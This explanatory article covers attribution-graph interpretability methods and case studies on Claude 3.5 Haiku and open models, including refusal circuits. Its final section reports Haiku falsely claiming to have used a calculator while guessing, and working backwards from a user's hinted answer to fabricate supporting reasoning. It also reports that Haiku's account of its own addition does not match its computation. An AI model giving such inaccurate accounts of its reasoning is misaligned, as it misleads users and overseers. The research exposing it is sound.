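$$\text{replacement} = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.20} = 0.80$$

The completeness score instead looks at each target separately. It is the share of a node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, averaged over all targets and weighted by their influence. The output itself counts with its probability, which is taken as 1 here. Errors supply 12.5% of the input to the output node, 10% of the input to G and none of the input to F:

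$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.875 + 0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.6875 \times 1}{1 + 0.75 + 0.6875} = \frac{2.2375}{2.4375} \approx 0.92$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it counts an error only at the node the error feeds directly. The replacement score also counts the error's effect on everything that reaches the output through that node. Suppose a token reaches the output through four features in a row, and errors supply 10% of the input at each of the five steps. Completeness would be 0.90, but the replacement score would be $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

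On the "telephone" prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a much higher replacement score than the per-layer transcoders, although completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. This is partly because per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, so the same error rate at each step lowers their replacement score more.

### Pruning and its price

The acronym prompt has about eight tokens, so at the average of 88 active features per token, its graph would have about 700 feature nodes, plus the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Most of these edges contribute very little, and the team removes them in two steps.

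The algorithm first prunes nodes, ranking them by influence and keeping the highest-ranked until they account for a set share of the total, 80% by default. It then recalculates the influences in the smaller graph and scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. In the toy graph, the edge from F to G would score $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which introduces an open-source library for the method, uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges in its example.

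With the default settings, a pruned graph typically has about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges than the original. The price is a loss of completeness, because a pruned node counts as an error from then on. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on another invented acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model continues with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
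|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04. Pruning from 137 to the default of 55 lowers it by another 0.13, and removing the last 28 nodes reduces it by 0.12. A graph with 55 nodes is much easier to study, but 30% of the input to its nodes, weighted by influence, comes from errors or from nodes the algorithm removed.

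The 80% threshold refers to a share of the nodes' total influence, not a share of the output explained. The influences in the toy graph sum to 2.4375 rather than 1 because an effect that passes from E through F and G counts at all three nodes. Removing a single node can also lower the replacement score more than the node's rank suggests. If the algorithm removed F, the only remaining path from E to the output would be the weak one through G, and the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.11.

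Influence is still a better basis for pruning than a feature's activation or the strength of its direct edge to the output. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by direct edge strength and then activation.

Long conversations are still a problem, because the number of nodes grows with every token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce the graph before pruning. They train sparse autoencoders on the model's average activation over a whole turn, so each feature has one node per turn instead of one per token. These features describe general properties of a turn, such as its style or whether its answer is wrong. But averaging removes the details of individual tokens, so such a graph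 could hardly show how a model builds an acronym.

### Reading a graph

Researchers study the pruned graph in an interactive display that arranges nodes by token and layer. When they select a node, they see its strongest inputs and outputs. If the node is a feature, they also see the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely.

They use this information to label the features. Input features, which respond to particular words, and output features, which promote particular tokens, are the easiest to label. One input feature is active on "digital" and related words such as "digitize". The output feature that Ameisen and colleagues label "say dag" is most active on texts unrelated to the invented organization, including patents that mention a coating named Aquadag and an article about the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament. In every case, the next token is "dag".

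Labeling features in the middle layers requires more judgment. One is active on the first letter or two of an unfinished acronym after an opening parenthesis, so the team labeled it as continuing an acronym. Another is active on the first letter of capitalized strings that don't seem to be acronyms, and it makes acronym-like letters less likely. The team tentatively labeled it as suppressing acronyms, because its examples had nothing else obvious in common.

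Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels suggested by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. In their study of addition, the researchers labelled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could plot the feature's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, but such a complete check isn't possible for most subjects.

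The researchers next group similar features into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, for example, three features are active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in a different form or context, but all three contribute the information that it starts with D and have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one unit. They look for features that promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction, but what counts as similar depends on the prompt and on the claim they want to make. An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the connections between their members.

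The simplified acronym graph has three main paths. The features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's initial in the right position, such as D in first place or A in second. The features promoting D and A activate a "say DA_" group, which, together with the features promoting G, activates "say DAG" and so raises the output's logit. Other features recognize that the text is in the middle of an acronym that starts with N. Direct edges also connect the word features to the output, passing only through attention heads.

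Grouping takes a lot of time and depends on the researcher. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or by their connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* offers an automatic pipeline that selects features until they account for 95% of the total influence, replaces groups of them with supernodes, and calculates versions of the completeness and replacement scores that count only grouped features. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams, because these leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that detect a math problem in an addition prompt. This makes the diagrams easier to follow, but readers can't tell from them how much of the computation is missing.

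### Testing a graph by intervention

Researchers can test the graph's predictions in the original model. If "DAG" depends on the path from "Group" through the features for G, then suppressing the "Group" features should weaken the features for G and make the model produce a different ending, while the path for D and A should continue to work. When Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations of the "Group" features by −1, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. The most probable output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. All of these contain "DA", as one would expect if the model had lost only the last initial.

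The team also tested the other words. Suppressing "Digital" weakened the features for D, and suppressing "Analytics" weakened those for A. Each intervention also weakened "say DA_", which depends on both words.

Interventions can also test whether two paths run in parallel or one after the other. The model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% probability. In the graph, one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another leads from Jordan's name to basketball features, which also have negative edges to "football". Suppressing the group of features at the start of either path had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group. This suggests that the paths run largely in parallel, because if one group acted mainly through the other, suppressing it should have weakened the other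 group strongly too.

Intervening on a cross-layer feature takes some care, because the feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure that they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output $y^k$ of every MLP layer $k$.
2. They choose a multiplier $M$ for the feature's activation $a_s$ and a last layer $\ell$ for the intervention.
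3. They run the model again with the same attention patterns. In the layers up to $\ell$ to which the feature writes, they replace each MLP output with the recorded one plus the change in what the feature writes:

$$\tilde{y}^{k} = y^{k} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{dec,s}^{k}$$

4. After layer $\ell$, the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual. The researchers then compare the activations of later features and the output probabilities with those of the first run.

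An alternative to constrained patching is to run the model normally and add the feature's decoder vector, scaled by the desired change, at every layer, but this could count the same effect twice. Take a feature that reads at layer 1 and writes 1.0 in some direction at layer 2 and 0.5 in the same direction at layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may have produced its 0.5 in response to what layer 2 wrote. If so, adding 1.0 at layer 2 makes layer 3 produce an extra 0.5, and adding the decoder vector at layer 3 supplies another 0.5, for a total of 1.0. Over many layers, the excess can become large. Constrained patching prevents this by setting the output of layer 3 to its recorded value plus 0.5, whatever happened in layer 2.

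However, the fixed layers can't respond to the intervention. If the range extended to the last layer, every MLP output would be set in advance, and the test would not show how the model reacts. The choice of $\ell$ therefore affects the result. For example, the "Analytics" features work mainly through groups in layer 13 and later. These groups can react if the range ends well before layer 13, but if the range includes them, their contributions to the output don't change. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues chose the $\ell$ that reduced the output's logit the most, which makes the reported effects look as strong as possible.

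Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range, so they can respond to the change and pass it on. This captures more of the feature's effect, but each recalculation passes through the transcoder again and adds more error. It also tests a particular path less precisely. Hanna and colleagues make iterative patching the default in their library and offer constrained patching as an option.

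In either case, the first link of a path is a weak test. The intervention changes the next feature through the same decoder, encoder and attention patterns that determined the edge, so that feature is nearly certain to change as predicted. A more informative test is whether features further along the path and the output also change as predicted.

Researchers often push features to negative values, as in the "Group" experiment, because setting them to zero frequently doesn't change the answer. Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and $M = -1$ removes twice that amount. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this overcompensation is needed because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism. Constrained patching leaves out whatever the feature writes after the last layer of the range. Other features with a similar role, or the error terms, may also supply the same information.

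The effect of suppressing a group also depends on its size. The group that promotes A in second place has one feature, while the group for D has six. Suppressing the group for A barely changed the logit for "DAG" at $M = -1$ but visibly changed it at $M = -5$. To add a feature that was not active on the prompt, researchers often set it well above its normal range. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses default multipliers of −2 to suppress features and 20 to amplify them. JumpReLU never produces a negative activation, so a test at −5 puts the model in a state that the feature could not cause. This test can show that the feature can change the answer, but not how much it contributed at its normal strength.

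## What have attribution graphs shown about how models reach their answers?

Most of the evidence comes from case studies by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers learned something from the graph for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the case studies from these successes and call them a biased sample. Each case is meant as evidence that a mechanism operates in the model on at least some prompts.

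To guard against confirmation bias, the team labeled the features and grouped them into supernodes before measuring the effects of any intervention, and it tried to run those experiments only after choosing a case. The choice of cases should therefore be biased more toward readable graphs than toward successful experiments.

### Steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer

The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin", one through Texas features and a shortcut that bypasses them. Features for "state" also contribute to the Texas features, and features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both raise the logit of "Austin", partly through direct edges and partly through a "say Austin" group. The shortcut also contributes to the "say Austin" group.

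Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. When the researchers multiplied the "Dallas" features by −2, the Texas features weakened, but "say a capital" hardly changed. The model then predicted the capitals of other states, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing "say a capital" had the opposite effect, and the model no longer named a capital.

A swap tests the middle step more directly. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that passes through California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features instead. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki:

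| Features activated in place of Texas | Multiplier | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople (93%) |

The last row is the most striking because few texts can have connected Dallas with Constantinople. The model seems to look up the capital of whatever place the middle features represent. But places other than US states needed a multiplier of 8, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the features for these places fit less naturally into this circuit. The swaps also can't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes, because at −2 the Texas features make "Austin" less likely, which may cancel whatever the shortcut adds.

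The team found a similar hidden step in a medical prompt. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and it asks which one other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of a dangerous pregnancy complication called preeclampsia. The prompt never names preeclampsia, but features for it were active. Their strongest inputs came from features for pregnancy and blood pressure, and they fed into features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

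Another medical graph was harder to interpret. Given a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, Haiku would ask him about chest pain, a good question for telling heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The graph contains features for both conditions, but the listed symptoms contribute only weakly to the features for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other.

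The two-step path and the shortcut both appear in another model as well. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B, a small and fairly weak model, activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features on prompts such as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". It also uses direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Google trained Gemma, so the result is not peculiar to Anthropic's training.

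The review also describes a hidden step in how a model processes grammar. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can mean that the suspect changed the file, or "the file" can start a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama 3.2 1B that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing these features changed how the model continued the fragment. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. Human experts derived the final circuits from the graphs.

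### A rhyme at the line break

A model that produces one token at a time could write a rhyming line by improvising and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or by choosing the last word early and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise. When they asked it for a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

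The graph for "rabbit" was not what the researchers expected, because important parts of it were at the newline token, before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The features for the two words appear to be the model's ordinary ones, with no special connection to planning.

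When the line was fixed up to "starving", suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline gave "habit" a probability of 95%. Replacing the "it" sound with an "ee" sound made "chimpanzee" the most likely ending. Similar steering at any other token had no effect.

The researchers also let the model write the whole second line again, 500 times for each intervention:

| Intervention at the newline | Most frequent last words |
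|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%, several others at about 1% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |

Even without an intervention, fewer than a quarter of the lines ended in "rabbit", so the features at the newline are better described as representing several candidate last words than a single decision.

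These results show that the newline features affect the last word. To examine whether they also shape the words leading up to it, the researchers used a graph for the word "like". In that graph, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which in turn promote "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", whose different construction suits the new ending.

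To test how general the effect was, the team injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, the figure presumably covers both injections in each poem, 50 cases in all. The published successes include a "rabbit" injection that ended in "a timid hare", so 70% may be slightly too high. The figure measures only the last word, not whether the rest of the line led up to it. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

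The most thorough test of planning in open models is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). It is not fully independent, since Ameisen is the first author of Anthropic's methods paper and Hanna did the work as an Anthropic fellow. They call a behavior planning only if an internal representation meets two conditions. It must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write a context that suits that word or concept (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" would probably fail the second condition, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

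They first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a much simpler task than poetry. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always chose "a".

In Hanna and Ameisen's graphs, features for "accountant" promote features for "an". Setting accountant-type features to zero made correct answers with "an" less likely, and multiplying them by 5 corrected many wrong ones. Neither change had much effect on answers with "a", which the models favor by default. Most of the effect must pass through the features for the article, because it became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, leaving only the direct effect that the "accountant" feature happens to have on the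 logit of "an".

When writing couplets, Qwen-3 14B produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but unlike Haiku, it showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy features for its rhyme sound. This is much closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku.

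Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. With this steering, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test for backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the steered model complete each. The model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the steered one, so the steering had changed the earlier words without making them a better preparation for the rhyme.

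In a few couplets, Qwen-3 14B did activate features for a specific upcoming word, such as one that promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night". When the researchers injected such features into simple stories, the larger models sometimes produced whole phrases that fit the word. This planning covers a few words at most.

The Qwen results don't clearly contradict the Haiku result, because Haiku may be more capable and because the main Qwen test steered towards a sound, whereas the Haiku test steered towards a word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) provides some evidence that size matters. It trains probes on 1,000 synthetic couplets to predict the rhyming word from the model's activations. The newline had no advantage distinguishable from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it had a clear advantage in the largest model of each family. However, probes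 can't show whether the models use this information. The forward half of the poem finding has therefore held up on larger open models, while the evidence for the backward half comes mainly from Haiku.

Some details of how models find a rhyme do recur. Qwen-3 represents the sound of "-ayed" with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. The joint review describes models that seem to find rhymes for "bent" using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features specific to "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the models combine these approximate clues or whether the transcoder has split a single representation into several features.

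### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's companion paper on the method traces how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph contains two main kinds of path that run in parallel, and it has no step in which the model carries a one.

One path in the graph for 36 + 59 handles the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The other path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 contributes to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

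The features that respond to a pair of inputs act like entries in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. Suppose a feature is supposed to detect any sum of 5 directly from the two inputs. Its preactivation $h$ is then a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold $\theta$. Their total exceeds $2\theta$, so at least one term on the right must be above $\theta$ too. The feature would therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which don't add up to 5. A model can avoid the error by first detecting particular pairs and then combining all the pairs that give the same sum.

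The researchers tested the paths by multiplying groups of features by −1. When they suppressed the features for an input ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the features for an input ending in 9 instead, the model answered 91. Adding the remaining last digit to itself would explain only the first answer, since 9+9 ends in 8 but 6+6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The tests support the separation into two paths better than they support any account of what the last-digit path does when it is damaged.

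Haiku gave a different explanation when asked how it had arrived at 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also computed a graph for the answer in that conversation and found the same input, lookup and sum features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. Similar mismatches occur in longer written reasoning.

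The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one of them, a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as the lookup table would suggest. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the features for 4+5 both promote "9" as an answer and help the model use 9 as an intermediate result.

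A lookup table may not be the best description of how models add. Kantamneni and colleagues found that language models represent numbers on a helix and argued that they add by trigonometric operations on it. The joint review notes that attribution graphs for addition don't recover this geometry. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, but not the shape of a representation. The separate lookup features may therefore be pieces of a smooth structure that the transcoder has broken up.

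*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies the "greater-than" task in GPT-2, a behavior that researchers had already explained by other means. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. According to the joint review, the cross-layer transcoder produced readable features that help with the task. One is active only if the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it suppresses smaller numbers and promotes larger ones. Others promote large numbers whatever the first year is. Another promotes even numbers after an odd year, which has no obvious use here. The results fit the picture of several crude rules working together, although the features were more specific to particular inputs than the earlier account of this circuit suggested.

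### The same concept in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for "small" and for antonyms lead to features for "large" that are active in many languages. Separate features track the language of the prompt, partly from the opening quotation mark, and determine the language in which the model answers.

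The supernodes labeled as multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 are active on all three prompts, but only 10 appear in all three pruned graphs, which keep the features that matter most for the answer.

The team changed each part of the computation separately. When it replaced the "small" features with "hot" features from an English prompt, the model answered with the word for "cold" in each prompt's language. This needed a multiplier of only 1.5. Replacing the antonym features with English synonym features also worked in all three languages, producing "little" in English and words for "tiny" in the other two, but only with a multiplier well above the normal range. The effect began at about 4, and the reported tests use 6. Swapping the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

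These graphs show that antonym features are involved in turning "small" into "large", but not how. The features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, and attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues offer this as a concrete counterexample to their own method.

Researchers also had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. This overlap was largest in the middle layers and small near the input and output. Haiku had more overlap than the 18-layer research model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still has a special role in Haiku, because the shared features often have stronger direct connections to English words, while other languages depend more on additional features that promote words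 in that language.

This left open whether the shared middle layers come from the dominance of English in the training data. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90% to 20%. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model on equal amounts of every language.

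To measure how multilingual a feature $f$ is, they counted the text samples in each language on which it is active and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares $p_l$:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

The normalized score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. A feature whose activity is split evenly between two languages would score about 0.43.

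In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever share of the training data was English. A model trained only on the other four languages followed the same pattern, as did Llama 3.2 1B. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern. A high score alone doesn't prove that a feature has the same meaning in every language, but the attribution graphs also had clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers and language-specific ones at both ends. The main finding from Haiku has therefore held up, even in a model trained without English.

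Two details generalized less well. Features that track the language through a quotation mark appeared in the antonym prompt but not consistently in others. Graphs for function words such as determiners also stayed largely language-specific. Harrasse and colleagues could replace one output language with another by changing a small set of frequently active features in the last layers, whereas the Haiku experiment changed features in the first few layers. The two results are compatible because the late features get their language information from earlier ones.

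### Known and unknown names

Language models learn to continue text plausibly, which often means guessing. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name it could not know, and it continued with "pickleball". When they asked Haiku, in its usual role as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

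In the graph for the apology, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. This group receives input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining to answer appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

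Michael Jordan's name instead activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" groups, and the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines unless something it recognizes suppresses the refusal, so it does not have to detect that it lacks an answer.

The results of interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although the graph suggested it would. The other effects required strong interventions compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they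 found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit may explain some invented answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said it could not name one with confidence. Several "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy but not for Batson. Apparently the model recognized Karpathy's name, and this was enough to suppress the default even though it did not know any of his papers. Strongly suppressing these features made Haiku decline to answer about Karpathy as well.

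Earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, which used a different method, supports the starting point of this account. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features affect whether a model judges itself able to answer. The attribution graphs add that the model declines to answer by default, and show how recognizing an entity overrides that default. This explains why Haiku attempted an answer about Karpathy. But a model can also invent facts about a subject it has correctly recognized and knows well, and this circuit would not prevent that.

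## What have they shown about refusals, false explanations and hidden goals?

Haiku sometimes refuses requests it could answer because the answers could cause harm, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does this. They also used attribution graphs to check whether Haiku's written reasoning matches its computation, and to study a model that other researchers had trained to conceal a goal.

### From particular harms to a refusal

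Mixing bleach and ammonia produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with either chemical, but it refused when Lindsey and colleagues asked for one about cleaning with both. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the team traced back from the word "I" as a proxy for the decision to refuse.

In the graph, features for bleach, ammonia and cleaning lead to features for the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals. These contribute to a "harmful request" group, which activates refusal features and then features that promote "I". Features that recognize a conversation between a user and the assistant also contribute. The graph also contains features for another possible response, which are active when an assistant warns a user about a danger. The assistant and refusal features suppress this group. The researchers suspect that training favored Haiku's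 standard apology so strongly that the model suppresses an otherwise appropriate warning.

They then pushed three groups of features to negative values, one group at a time, and each intervention had a different result:

- Without the danger features, Haiku wrote the advertisement. It did add a warning eventually, because the intervention did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in its own response.
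- Without the "harmful request" features, it did not refuse, but its text read more like a public safety announcement than an advertisement.
- Without the features for a conversation with a user, it immediately warned against mixing the two chemicals.

Damage to almost any part of the circuit might stop the refusal, so the differences are more informative than the loss of the refusal. When the researchers suppressed only the "harmful request" features, Haiku still described the danger, so it seems to represent the danger separately from the judgment that it should refuse. The graph also predicts the immediate warning once nothing suppresses the warning features.

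To find out whether other refusals work similarly, the researchers examined the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly features affect one another regardless of the prompt. Many of the features that feed into a general "harmful request" feature represent particular harms, such as assassination or blackmail, and are also active outside conversations with an assistant. The weights also connect the general feature to refusal features in later layers.

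The team checked this explanation by computing graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry Bench, a public dataset, and ranking features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and the global weights between them were strong. The ranking does not separate features that promote refusal from those that oppose it, but the team found that features for particular harms have positive connections to the general ones. The check covers far more prompts than the bleach example, but its evidence comes from graphs and weights rather than interventions.

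Features for particular harms, such as one for backdoors in computer hacking, are active mostly in ordinary text like that used for pretraining, while the general "harmful request" features are active mostly in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text also contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about many separate harms during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general representation of a harmful request, which triggers refusal.

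The hypothesis is plausible, but the missing refusal features are weak evidence for it. A transcoder learns features for what is common in its training text. Ordinary web pages and books contain few examples of assistants refusing requests, so a transcoder trained on them might lack refusal features even if the model had them. Comparing the connections in the same model before and after fine-tuning would test the hypothesis more directly.

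Earlier studies of other models found a single direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. In Haiku, the influential features form several loose groups, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than a single yes-or-no classifier. The researchers also suspect that the direction from the earlier studies represents harm in general rather than refusal. They note, however, that Haiku may simply have had stronger safety training than those models.

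*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* also identifies separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, in this case in GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It does this by steering the model's activations and altering its written reasoning. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's behavior smoothly, although strong steering damaged its capabilities. The refusal direction was easier to detect in the activations but less reliable for steering. These results fit the distinction in Haiku's graphs, but they don't test whether one representation feeds into the other.

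Lindsey and colleagues also examined a case in which Haiku began to comply with a request and then refused. It apparently did not refuse at first because it had not yet combined its features for the dangerous subject with those for a request for instructions.

A graph for the first word of a refusal is informative in Haiku because the model decides there whether to refuse. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that in four open models this reasoning influences whether the model refuses. The outcome varied much less when the researchers held the reasoning fixed. In a graph for the first word of such a model's answer, the chain of thought would be part of the prompt, so researchers would also need graphs for the reasoning.

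### Three ways to arrive at an 8

Earlier studies of misleading chains of thought had mainly changed the prompt or the reasoning and compared the model's responses. Lindsey and colleagues tried to tell accurate from inaccurate reasoning by tracing the mechanism behind a single response. They asked Haiku to solve three problems step by step. In two of them, the user also claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The symbol $\lfloor x \rfloor$ means that $x$ is rounded down to a whole number:

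| Problem | User's hint | Haiku's value for the root or cosine | Haiku's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lfloor 5\sqrt{0.64} \rfloor$ | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| $\lfloor 5\cos(23423) \rfloor$ | none | −0.8939 | −5 | 3 |
| $\lfloor 5\cos(23423) \rfloor$ | 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 |

The cosine is in fact about 0.755, but Haiku has no direct way to compute it. In all three responses, the first decimal digit of the intermediate value is 8, and the researchers traced back from that digit.

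The graph matches the written reasoning for the square root. Features for 64 and for taking a square root activate features for the square root of 64, which activate features that promote "8".

When asked for the cosine without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation. The researchers conclude that the model was probably guessing, and they call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making statements without regard for the truth. However, the graph is incomplete, so the model may have done a calculation that the transcoder failed to capture. The guess may also have had a statistical basis, because the cosine of a randomly chosen angle is more likely to be close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

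With the hint, Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer, 4. Features for 4 combined with features for 5 and for dividing by 5 to activate a feature for 4/5 = 0.8, which promoted "8". The features for 5 responded both to the problem and to an earlier line of Haiku's response, which gave multiplying by 5 as the next step. Haiku presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine, but it had chosen the number that would lead to the user's answer. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

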